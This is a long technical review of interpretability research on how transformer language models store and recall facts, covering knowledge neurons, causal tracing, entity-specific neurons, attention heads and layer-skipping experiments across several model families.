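In their 2020 paper, Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer and found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that most strongly activated each one. Graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. One neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. In layers 1 to 9 the texts mostly shared wording, often just the last word, while in layers 10 to 16 they mostly shared a topic.

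To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the model's output matrix to rank every word in the vocabulary. They then compared the top-ranked word with the word that came next in the text that most activated that value's neuron. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing. For one neuron in layer 15, the top-ranked word was "part". It was also the next word in 92% of the 50 texts that activated the neuron most, including one that ended "owing in large".

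These results are better evidence that neurons store phrases and topics than that they store facts. Even in the upper layers, the top-ranked word was wrong for more than 96% of neurons. In at least 68% of cases, a layer's top word differed from the top word of every neuron in it. When some neuron agreed with its layer, the word was a very common one, such as "the" or "of", 60% of the time. The examples include no neuron for a particular person or fact, but only 160 of the 65,536 neurons were sampled.

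### A handful of neurons per fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for facts directly. They used BERT, an older 12-layer model that fills in a blank from the words on both sides of it. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored every MLP neuron at the blank. Let w̄ be the neuron's normal activation on this prompt, and P(w) the probability of "Dublin" when the researchers set that activation to w. The score is

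w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

which adds up the slope of P as the activation rises from zero to normal. When only one neuron changes, this integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the probability that the model would lose if the neuron were off.

A neuron might score highly because it responds to the wording of the prompt rather than the fact, so Dai and colleagues wrote each fact in several ways and kept neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum in more than 70% of the versions. They then adjusted the 70% cutoff for each relation until the average fact had between two and five neurons. Their average of 4.13 neurons per fact, over 27,738 facts, is therefore largely a result of this adjustment and doesn't measure how many neurons a fact takes up.

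Setting these neurons to zero lowered the right answer's probability by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. Some drop was expected, since the score selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability. A 29% drop is still large for about four neurons out of 36,864, but more than two thirds of the probability remained.

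The neurons seem to respond to more than the subject. Dai and colleagues measured an average activation of 0.485 on web texts that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out. The average was 0.019 on texts that contained the subject but had a random word blanked out. A fact table would produce this difference, because its key combines the subject with the relation, such as "Ireland" with "capital". A neuron that only promotes "Dublin" would produce it too, since Dublin is the missing word only in the first set. Individual examples count against the second explanation. The neurons for Ireland's capital were strongly active on a sentence calling Dublin the capital of Ireland, and inactive on one about enjoying Dublin in "Ireland's famed city". But a neuron for capitals in general would also show this pattern.

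Some of the neurons do appear to be general in this way. Two facts shared 1.23 neurons on average if they had the same relation and 0.09 if they had different relations. For four relations, Dai and colleagues took the 20 neurons most common among the relation's facts and set their value vectors to zero. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 37–141% on that relation and by 1–10% on others. These neurons serve a relation regardless of subject, so they are entries in neither a fact table nor an entity record. Distinguishing those two possibilities would require knowing how many neurons two facts about the *same subject* share, but they grouped facts only by relation.

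"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" also reports an attempt to rewrite facts. For each fact, the edit subtracted the old answer's embedding from the value vectors of the fact's neurons and added eight times the embedding of a new answer. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34% of cases, compared with none when random neurons were edited. This shows that the neurons strongly influence the output. It is weaker evidence that they stored the old fact, because the edit makes them promote the new answer regardless of what they did before.

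### The same search finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They gave BERT sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that horses" would be ungrammatical. The search found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Both were in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts, and the search localized grammar to a few neurons about as well as it localized facts.

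Zeroing the plural neuron also made words like "several" and "both" less likely, although the search had used only the four words above. But it had the same effect on "scattered", which is more common before plurals but can also go with a singular noun ("scattered rioting"). Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule. Zeroing it also rarely changed the model's choice. In the most affected test, BERT preferred the correct form in 94.8% of cases, down from 100%. For facts, they cite an earlier evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

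The grammar result shows that finding a few influential neurons isn't a sign of factual storage in particular, but MLP layers could still hold facts as well as grammar. We would also expect a weak effect on the model's choices if each item were spread over many neurons. The conclusion depends partly on what counts as knowledge. If a layer stores the pattern that "Ottawa" follows "the capital of Canada is", it has an entry in a fact table, whether or not we call that entry knowledge.

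Niu and colleagues make a better argument, based on inconsistency. They used ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for rewriting a fact in an MLP layer, to change Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain. If the model used a coherent entity state, we would expect these answers to change together. We would not expect this from a fact table or an entity record, because changing what the model retrieves for Canada needn't change what it retrieves for Ottawa.

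Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, applied Dai and colleagues' method to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, using 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, whereas neurons that stored facts should differ from fact to fact. Zeroing a prompt's top 20 neurons together raised the right answer's probability by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh argues that these neurons push the output towards common words such as "the", so removing them lets through a factual signal that attention has already delivered.

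That increase is hard to reconcile with the definition of the score, since zeroing a single neuron with a high positive score should lower the probability. Either the 20 neurons interact, or Balogh's ranking differs from the original, for example by ignoring the score's sign. His experiment also covers only one layer of a small model, and he leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts. Other researchers still accept the original interpretation. Garcia and colleagues, for instance, cite Dai and colleagues' study among "strong empirical evidence" that MLP layers store facts.

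Both sides of this dispute look mainly at neurons close to the answer. Dai and colleagues scored neurons at the blank and found most of the high-scoring ones in the top layers, and Balogh tested only the last layer. In the three-step outline of recall, the model retrieves information about the subject much earlier, at the last token of the subject's name.

### Athletes and their sports

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind study of how Pythia 2.8B recalls an athlete's sport, examined this earlier stage. The researchers selected 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

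In layers 0 and 1, attention heads copy the first name to the last token of the surname. For a two-token name such as Michael Jordan, the result is close to the sum of a "Michael" vector and a "Jordan" vector. MLP layers 2 to 6 then convert this sum into a vector from which a linear map can extract the athlete's sport.

Google DeepMind's team tested this description by removing nearly everything else. They dropped the text before the name and replaced the output of attention heads from layer 2 onwards with averages. They also built the linear map from the weights of a layer 16 attention head that normally carries the sport to the end of the prompt. This reduced model produced the right sport for 85% of athletes at layer 6, and for up to 94% when the team included more MLP layers, compared with a third by chance.

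The MLP layers are needed because adding names together creates misleading similarities. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but someone named Michael Duncan may not. A single neuron can avoid this confusion by computing ReLU(M + J − 1), where M is 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if the surname is Jordan and 0 otherwise. The neuron outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for anyone who shares only one of his names.

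The simplest lookup made from such neurons would work in one step. Each neuron would recognise a set of athletes directly from their names and write everything the model knows about them. Each athlete would have many neurons, so that their errors average out. Google DeepMind's team tested three predictions of this hypothesis, and all three failed:

- The five MLP layers should work independently of one another. But performance fell when the team cut the connections between them, especially those leading out of layer 2.
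- The same neurons should matter for every fact about an athlete. The team measured how much each neuron affected nine facts about Michael Jordan, and the effects were almost uncorrelated from one fact to another. The only moderate correlation was between the years of his NBA draft and of an Olympics, possibly just because both are years.
- The neurons that pass on the sport should themselves detect the combination of names. In the median case they did only about 23% of this work, and earlier neurons had done the rest.

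A second hypothesis was that early layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code, so that Michael Jordan no longer resembles Michael Smith, and later layers look up that code. The early layers do scramble names to some extent. On a scale from 0 (a layer fully preserves the additive structure of names) to 1 (it destroys that structure), most of their outputs scored 0.6–0.7, compared with 0.2–0.4 after their weights were shuffled. But a layer that only scrambled names would process known and unknown ones alike, and these layers produced larger outputs for known names. Each athlete's sport also became steadily easier to read from layer to layer, without the sudden start expected where lookup was supposed to begin.

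The team did find one meaningful neuron, in layer 5. It was usually more active for baseball players than for other athletes, and replacing its activation with an average raised the model's prediction loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron is keyed to an attribute that many people share, though not exclusively, since it also responded to "External" in "External Links".

The team suggests it got no further because there may be no simpler parts to find. When a task follows rules, a network can compute useful intermediate results, and researchers can look for them. No rule leads from the name Tim Duncan to basketball, so the weights have to store that pairing, and nothing in training favors storing thousands of such pairings in a way that people can follow. Small networks that the team trained on random labels for pairs of integers were no easier to understand. The team also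 had relatively little data, with 1,500 facts for five layers of about 10,000 neurons each.

One suggestion is to treat the early MLP layers as an extension of the embedding table, with rows for multi-token names such as "Michael Jordan" as well as for single tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues' design needs something like this before it can apply to real names.

The result for the nine facts complicates this comparison with a table of records. When the name comes first, the layers presumably add many facts to the vector at "Jordan" at once, as an entity record would. But the facts come mostly from different neurons, as in a fact table. So the same model could look like a fact table when researchers remove neurons and like an entity record when they swap attributes in the vector.

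### Neurons for entities

The Michael Jordan result is evidence against the entity cells that Yona and colleagues looked for, neurons that each help the model recall many facts about one entity. The idea comes from the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to only one person.

Dai and colleagues had kept the fact fixed and varied its wording. Yona and colleagues keep the entity fixed and vary the attribute, using phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump". Here the attribute comes before the name, so activations at the name could depend on it, and the aim is to find neurons for which they don't. For every MLP neuron, the researchers record the activation at the last token of the name. They subtract the neuron's average over 399 unrelated prompts and divide by its standard deviation over those prompts, which gives a standardised activation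 z. The neuron's stability score is then

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the prompts about the entity, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If z is 10 on one prompt and 12 on another, S is 121. If it is 2 and 20, the mean is the same but S is only about 13. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate cell for the entity.

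Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, so a neuron can score highly because two activations happen to be close. A neuron's score also doesn't drop if it responds to other entities. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron is the same for Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, for Troy and Helen of Troy, and for Japan and the Empire of Japan. Some neurons may therefore respond to the last word of a name. This can't be true of all of them, because the top neuron for Paris was the same in several scripts, and the one for the FBI was the same for the acronym and the full name.

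The researchers tested 200 popular entities in seven models. Qwen2.5-7B gave the clearest results. A search of all 28 of its layers found the top neuron in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the entities.

To test whether recall depends on these neurons, Yona and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors down to −3. Multiplying the Barack Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced the model's score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump fell only from 1.0 to 0.996. Of the 200 candidate neurons, 131 produced a selective loss of this kind without disrupting the model in general. Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons are necessary for recall. But a negative factor both removes a neuron's contribution and pushes the vector in the opposite direction. That push might make recall fail even if the model could recall the facts without the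 neuron.

They also tested whether activating a single neuron is enough to recover facts about an entity. They replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at X to an average over many entities. They then set one neuron to a value based on its usual activation for the missing entity. The test used the 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, meaning that the first token of a right answer was among its five most probable next tokens. Activating the missing entity's neuron recovered an answer in 63.3% of cases. The average vector alone recovered 1.8%, as did activating another entity's neuron. One neuron was enough for 41 of 79 entities, and using several raised that only to 42.

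A single neuron can thus steer the model to a particular entity, but it doesn't build the whole representation. The average vector already marks X as some kind of entity for later layers, so the neuron only has to indicate which one. Yona and colleagues tried nine injection strengths for each entity, from 1 to 200 times the neuron's usual difference from the average, and reported the best result. They acknowledge that this may inflate the success rate.

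The effects were much weaker in models from other families. In the table below, an injection counts as successful if it restores at least 30% of the answer's original probability and clearly beats both controls.

| Model | Selective loss when suppressed (of 200) | Recall restored by injection (of those) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
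| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The remaining two models are related to Qwen2.5-7B. The version trained to follow instructions had the same top neuron as Qwen2.5-7B for 190 of the 200 entities, so this training hardly changed the cells. Qwen3-8B also had its candidates in early layers, but suppression and injection worked less reliably. In OLMo-7B, suppressing a cell also harmed recall about the control entity.

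Popularity probably matters too. All 200 entities are popular, and Yona and colleagues found reliable cells more often for the more popular ones. The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B have about 114,000 neurons. If the model has learned about more entities than that, they can't each have their own neuron, and less popular ones would have to share, as athletes seem to in Pythia.

### A record or an identifier

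Entity cells, where they exist, are evidence for an entity record over a fact table with a separate neuron for each fact. One neuron affects recall of several facts about its entity, although the evidence for "several" is thin because each entity was tested with only two questions. Each cell is also a key-value pair, so these results are consistent with the key-value account, but they suggest that the key is the entity alone rather than the entity together with a relation.

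As with Engram's table, suppression and injection can't show whether a cell's value vector holds the entity's attributes or only identifies the entity. Yona and colleagues describe something closer to an identifier, writing that the cells "gate access to distributed factual circuits".

If one neuron identified Michael Jordan and separate lookups then retrieved each fact, that would also explain why different neurons matter for different facts about him. But then the identifying neuron should matter for all nine facts, and the Google DeepMind team saw no such pattern in layers 2 to 6 of Pythia. That neuron could be in an earlier layer, or identification could be spread over many neurons. The two studies also used different interventions. Replacing one neuron's activation with an average is much gentler than multiplying it by −3, and other neurons may compensate for the loss.

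None of these neuron experiments supports a coherent entity state, and most couldn't have, because suppressing an entity's cell removes all its attributes together whether or not they depend on one another. A neuron for a single attribute would allow a better test. If activating the baseball neuron for a basketball player also changed the league and team that the model names, those attributes would seem to depend on the sport, but the Google DeepMind team measured the neuron's effect only on the sport.

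## Evidence from tracing where an answer is computed

A search through single neurons can miss a process that involves many of them across several layers. Researchers can instead patch larger units, such as the whole vector at one token or the output of a whole layer, from one run into another. This shows at which token and layer the answer depends on the subject.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, using 1,000 facts that the model recalled correctly. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", the method has three steps:

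1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every activation. The right token ("Seattle") had an average probability of 27.0%.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves. The average probability fell to 8.5%.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer. The rest of the network then runs on from there.

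The vector's indirect effect is the rise in probability from the second run to the third. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows where a single clean vector can restore the answer.

Two regions stood out. One was the end of the prompt in the last layers, where the answer has to appear anyway, and the other was the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. Restoring one vector at that subject token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost to the noise on average.

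Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLP layers or attention layers instead of whole vectors. They restored ten neighbouring layers at once because a single layer's output had almost no effect. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6.

A further test restored a clean vector at the subject's last token while holding the later MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Clean vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. Doing the same with the attention outputs produced no such contrast. This suggests that the middle MLP layers must process a low-layer vector before it can lead to "Seattle", and that vectors from higher layers already contain the result of that processing.

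Meng and colleagues inferred from this that the middle MLP layers store the facts, and that each layer adds to a total that attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of these layers could hold any given fact equally well.

Later studies have mostly confirmed the map but disputed this interpretation of it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two regions in four models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The interpretation is in doubt because the noise hides which landmark the prompt is about, so restoring a vector brings back the subject's identity along with anything else the vector contains. The MLP layers might add "Seattle", or they might only combine the pieces of the name, as the Google DeepMind team found they must do for athletes. The map also predicts poorly where edits work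 best.

The averages also obscure exceptions in which GPT-2 XL doesn't need the whole name to recall a fact. When it recalls who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", and its recall of where Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered doesn't depend on the word "Electric".

### What the subject's vector contains

Causal tracing locates vectors that can restore an answer, but it doesn't show when information moves between tokens. In 2023, Geva and colleagues studied that movement by blocking attention from the final position to certain tokens. They set the chosen attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the corresponding weights zero. They blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, using about 1,200 correctly answered prompts per model.

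Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Part of the 60% drop was unrelated to the subject, because GPT models rely on the first token of a prompt whatever it is. With that token left unblocked, the largest drop for the subject was about 40%.

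To examine what the subject's vector contains by the time the final position uses it, Geva and colleagues multiplied the vector at the subject's last token by the output matrix and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They then calculated the attributes rate, which is the share of those 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words.

The rate reached nearly 50% in the upper layers, well above the rate at other positions. Hints in the name don't explain most of this, because the average embedding of the name's tokens gave a rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. Zeroing the outputs of ten early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL cut the rate by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

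In GPT-J, the top tokens for Joe Montana include "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". If the prompt begins with his name, the model already has information relevant to many questions about him before it processes any of them. This is the main observational evidence for fan-out.

However, a high attributes rate does not necessarily mean that a vector stores the subject's attributes. GPT-2's vector for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, yields "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand", "Bangkok" and "Buddhist". A vector that predicts which words tend to occur near a person's name would score well even if it did not encode which of those words was the person's country.

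The high-scoring words are also usually not the ones the model gives as answers. Geva and colleagues examined the cases in which an attention layer's output at the final position ranked the eventual answer first. In the subject's vector, that answer had an average rank of about 1,000 out of some 50,000 tokens. A few very low rankings may distort the average, but the typical answer was probably outside the top 50 tokens used to calculate the attributes rate. Geva and colleagues take the gap as evidence that attention plays a significant part in extracting the answer. The gap also means that the words used to measure enrichment are mostly not the answers that enrichment is supposed to help the model retrieve.

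Attention extracted the answer this way for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J, while the MLP layers at the final position did so for 31.3% and 41%. Giving the attention layers subject vectors from early layers, before enrichment, reduced extraction by up to half. So enrichment helps produce the answer, as well as adding related words to the vector.

Part of the answer may still come from the attention heads. For 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head mapped a token of the name directly to the answer, for example "iPod" to "Apple". This check used the tokens' raw embeddings, so it only approximates how a head responds to an enriched vector.

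### Partial answers that add up

If the final position queries the subject's vector, a head that reads the vector should return the attribute that the prompt requests. *Summing Up the Facts* tests this head by head, mainly in Pythia 2.8B. Because the step from the residual stream to the token scores is nearly linear, the researchers can calculate how much each head adds to the score of each possible next token, and how much of that amount comes from each token in the prompt.

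A head counts as a subject head if it draws more than ten times as much of the right answer's score from the subject as from the relation. A relation head has the reverse ratio. The rest are mixed heads.

Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one subject head still raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads raise the scores of many countries at once, and replacing their outputs with those from a prompt about someone else doesn't reduce performance on average. The MLP layers at the final position also raise the scores of the whole class of possible answers without favouring the right one. Mixed heads take both the right attribute from the subject and a range of suitable answers from the relation.

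The researchers explain the principle with a toy example. A network could recognise multiples of 6 by adding one point if a number is divisible by 2, adding another if it is divisible by 3, and subtracting 1.5. Only multiples of 6 score above zero, even though no single component tests for divisibility by 6.

These results complicate the idea that heads read only the relevant attribute from a single entity state. Several heads extract different attributes from the same vector, which is a kind of fan-out, but many do so whether or not those attributes are relevant to the prompt. The correct answer is selected when the heads' outputs are added together. It may also depend less on the entity's vector than it seems to. If relation heads have already raised the scores of all countries, a slight preference for Italy is enough to complete a prompt about which country the Colosseum is in.

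A second complication is that mixed heads often raise the score of the right answer even through what they read from the relation's tokens, apparently because information about the entity has already moved there. If so, the model also reads about the entity from tokens other than the entity's last one.

The dataset was small and handwritten, and a prompt counted as correct if the answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens. The method measures only what a component adds directly to the scores, so it misses heads that affect the scores only through other heads. The researchers report preliminary signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

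### One entity, different questions

A more direct test of fan-out changes the question but leaves the entity's vector alone. *Relation Before Entity* takes the vector at the final token of a prompt about the language of Japan and puts it into a run on the capital of France. If the vector carried a finished answer, the model would output "Japanese". With the vector inserted at the best middle layer, each of four models instead answered the first prompt's question for the second prompt's entity ("French" in this example) in 79–86% of cases, and copied the first prompt's answer in at most 11%.

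So in those layers, the vector at the final token carries the request but not the entity, and the model applies the request to whichever entity is in the prompt. In early layers, swapping the vector at the entity's token changed the answer to the one for the new entity 90–100% of the time, while swapping the vector at the final token did so in about 2.4% of cases. In late layers the pattern reversed, because the information had moved to the final token.

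This is good evidence that the model answers different requests using information from the same place, but it doesn't show whether that place holds the attributes or only an identifier.

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) examines the attention heads that read from the subject in four models with 7–8 billion parameters. Its prompts concern facts that change over time, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". Changing the relation altered which heads attend to the subject's last token far more than changing the year did. The researchers then selected the 10% of heads whose attention was most sensitive to the relation and removed only what those heads took from the subject. This changed the model's top prediction in 52–67% of prompts, compared with 8–12% for random heads that contributed similar amounts.

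In these models, then, the request helps determine which heads read the entity. This needn't contradict *Summing Up the Facts*, which also allows that a subject head's attention can depend on the relation.

The same experiments show that the entity's vector changes with the prompt. Moving the vector at "Ronaldo" from the 2010 prompt into a 2020 prompt made Real Madrid more likely and Juventus less likely, and barely changed the probabilities of his other clubs. A general "2010" shift, estimated from other people, reproduced at most about a quarter of this effect. So the model had adjusted its representation of Ronaldo to the year in a way that was specific to him.

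The final position also took the year directly from the prompt. This second route had almost no effect until MLP layers at the final position had processed the year. There the model can combine year, person and relation, as a fact table would. The effects of the two routes were roughly additive. The route through the subject supplied 64–75% of the effect for political offices but 20–46% for sports teams.

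Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) measure how much of an entity's representation carries over between questions in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*. In one example, they take questions about the programming language of SLIB, a software library, replace "SLIB" with "JDeveloper", and record how the model's vectors change halfway through the network. They then add this change to the model's vectors for a question about SLIB's developer. They compare the resulting shift between the answers "Oracle Corporation" and "Java" with the shift produced by replacing "SLIB" with "JDeveloper" in that question.

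Compared with predicting no shift, the transferred change reduced the error by 45% in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 49% in a Llama model with 1 billion. However, it mostly reproduced a shift that both questions shared, such as a move towards "Oracle Corporation" whether the question was about the developer or the language. Clean readers should have moved the answer to the developer question towards "Oracle Corporation" and the answer to the language question towards "Java". For the Llama model, the error in this relation-specific part of the shift rose by 11%.

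The small models were somewhat sensitive to the request. When the researchers added the same relation-neutral change to both questions, it reproduced the relation-specific part better than random changes did. Larger models also passed tests for this part on one new set of entities. A partial form of fan-out fits these results better than independent answers or a fully portable record.

### How many layers one fact needs

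Most of this work examines what is in the entity's vector at a given layer. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) try to find which layers must process the entity for the model to recall a particular fact. They tested Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), each on 2,000 prompts that the model had answered correctly.

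Their first operation, lock, copies the entity's vectors from one layer into all later layers, so they stop changing. The researchers look for the earliest layer at which they can do this and the model still answers correctly. On average it was layer 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting from 0, though some facts needed 15 or even 20 layers.

The second operation, isolate, tests whether the model can skip some of the layers before that point. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the researchers pass Merkel's vectors directly from one chosen layer to the next chosen layer. The layers in between receive vectors from the same prompt with Bill Gates as the subject. If the model still answers "German" instead of "English", it didn't need Merkel's information in the skipped layers.

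A search then makes each jump as long as possible. In the Merkel example, lock worked at layer 9. A jump from the embeddings to layer 5 produced "English", but a jump to layer 4 preserved "German", and the next jump could go straight from layer 4 to layer 8.

Paths had an average of 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, including the embeddings. This is strong evidence against each fact being stored in a single layer. The title's claim that the process is non-contiguous fits Qwen better than Llama, since 78.6% of Qwen's paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 33.1% of Llama's.

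Hochman and colleagues describe the attribute as fully available once lock succeeds. But lock shows only that the entity's own position needs no more processing, which could also be true if that position held an identifier rather than the attribute.

Most of the prompts name the relation before the entity, so the model could be computing Merkel's language just to answer this question. These results therefore can't show that the model adds attributes to the vector before it has read any request. The researchers found no strong difference when the entity came first, but they had few such prompts.

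They also tested whether later layers can work from the completed vector alone. The table shows the share of cases in which the model no longer gave the right answer.

| Change to the entity's vectors | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the completed vector with the other entity's from that point on | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Give the completed vector to all later layers, and the other entity's vectors to all earlier ones | 44.5% | 56.05% |
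| Give the completed vector to the path's layers and all later ones | 34.45% | 53.2% |
| Give the completed vector to every layer | 37.0% | 62.65% |

The first row shows that later layers need the completed vector, and the second shows that in about half of cases it isn't enough. Lock succeeded with the same vector for the same facts, but it leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so the difference must come from information that other tokens receive from the entity before its vector is complete. In a separate test, 50.1% of Llama's paths and 63.8% of Qwen's needed at least one layer to pass correct information about the entity to later tokens. About 15% needed this as early as layer 0, which is hard to explain if only finished attributes move between tokens.

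The failures may have occurred because the earlier layers still represented Bill Gates, so later tokens received evidence for him that outweighed a good vector for Merkel. Many failures remain in the last row, where Gates is removed altogether, but that intervention gives the first layers a vector they would never normally receive. Both interventions are imperfect, and the exact failure rates probably depend on how the vectors were replaced. Even so, the results count against the simplest version of an entity record, in which the model completes one vector and all later tokens then read from it. Later tokens seem to use information from several stages as the model builds its representation of the entity.

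When the search could end at any layer, it found a different working path for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended much later, around layer 14 in Llama and 18 in Qwen. For about a third of prompts, the researchers could join the start of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer.

This redundancy makes it hard to say where any fact is stored. The later layers may be able to process an unprepared entity vector much as the early ones do, so the redundancy doesn't require two copies of the fact. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model uses the alternative paths in normal operation. When they filled the skipped layers with Merkel's most recent vector instead of Gates's, the alternative paths ended later still, at about layers 18 and 21. They suggest that redundancy and multi-step processing could explain why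 tracing doesn't predict where edits work, since an edit may succeed by changing a necessary step rather than the place where the fact is stored.

### Recall without an explicit identity

Hochman and colleagues tested whether a model first identifies Angela Merkel and then looks up her language. They used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into another prompt and has the model describe it. Their prompt listed names with descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ended with a placeholder for the vector. They counted an entity's identity as explicit if the model wrote out the entity's full name.

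Such a vector appeared along only 12.9% of the main paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen, and along 9.1% and 6.6% of the alternative paths, respectively. Most facts don't seem to depend on a stage from which the model can name the entity.

This can be reconciled with the entity cells of Yona and colleagues, single neurons that can steer recall towards one entity, because a vector can identify Merkel to the heads that retrieve her language without enabling the model to spell her name in an unrelated prompt. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The cells were less reliable in both models than in Qwen2.5-7B, which Hochman and colleagues didn't test. An explicit identity stage may exist for some popular entities in some models, but neither study gives much support for it as a general account of recall.

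### Attention in Qwen models

Most of the early evidence for MLP storage came from GPT models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, extended the tests to 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They used 100 correctly recalled facts and focused on the subject's last token.

In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, restoring early MLP outputs after corruption had a large effect, as in the original causal tracing. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, the notable effect came from restoring early attention outputs instead. Choe and colleagues then zeroed the outputs of five layers at a time and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were still close in meaning to words associated with the subject. Removing early attention greatly reduced this number in the two Qwen-type models. They conclude that these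 models store many facts in early attention layers, and that attention contributes more to recall than MLP layers do.

Another of their tests supports the opposite conclusion. They restored a clean vector but held one module at its corrupted values in the layers where its effects were most concentrated. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, doing this to attention reduced the restored effect by 8%, while doing it to the MLP layers reduced it by 84%. For the DeepSeek model, the figures were about zero and 84%. The researchers suggest that this test is unsuitable for attention because information can bypass a blocked attention layer.

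That is possible, but early attention could also have large effects without storing the facts. The MLP layers may need attention to combine the parts of a name first, as with the athletes' names in Pythia. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) offers this explanation for a similar early attention effect in GPT-J, where a follow-up test suggested that attention wasn't an important route for the facts. This explanation would also account for both results in Qwen, since recall would need attention to assemble the name and MLP layers to process it.

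The results don't divide neatly by model family either. Early attention also mattered in GPT-2 Large and, in the zeroing test, in Llama 3.2 3B. One of the larger DeepSeek models built on Qwen gave inconsistent results. The balance between attention and MLP layers seems to vary from model to model, so findings from GPT-2 don't establish how a Qwen model builds an entity's vector.

### Backup routes and unnatural activations

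If restoring a component has a large effect, that component can lead to the answer, given everything else in that run. Removing a component may have little effect even when the model normally uses it, because another route can take over. This is a practical problem in Llama and Qwen, which have alternative paths, so removing any one layer's contribution to a fact may leave a working path intact. Blocking attention between two tokens can also miss a real effect, because information may already have moved between them in an earlier layer. Geva and colleagues blocked several neighbouring layers together to reduce this leakage.

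Patching also puts the network into states that ordinary text may never produce. In causal tracing, the network combines one clean vector with vectors computed from a noisy name. In the isolate test, some layers process Merkel and others process Gates. A component may respond strongly to such a mixture without having the same role in normal recall. The size of the disturbance also matters. When Meng and colleagues used much weaker noise, the corrupted run differed too little from the clean one to measure the effects of individual vectors.

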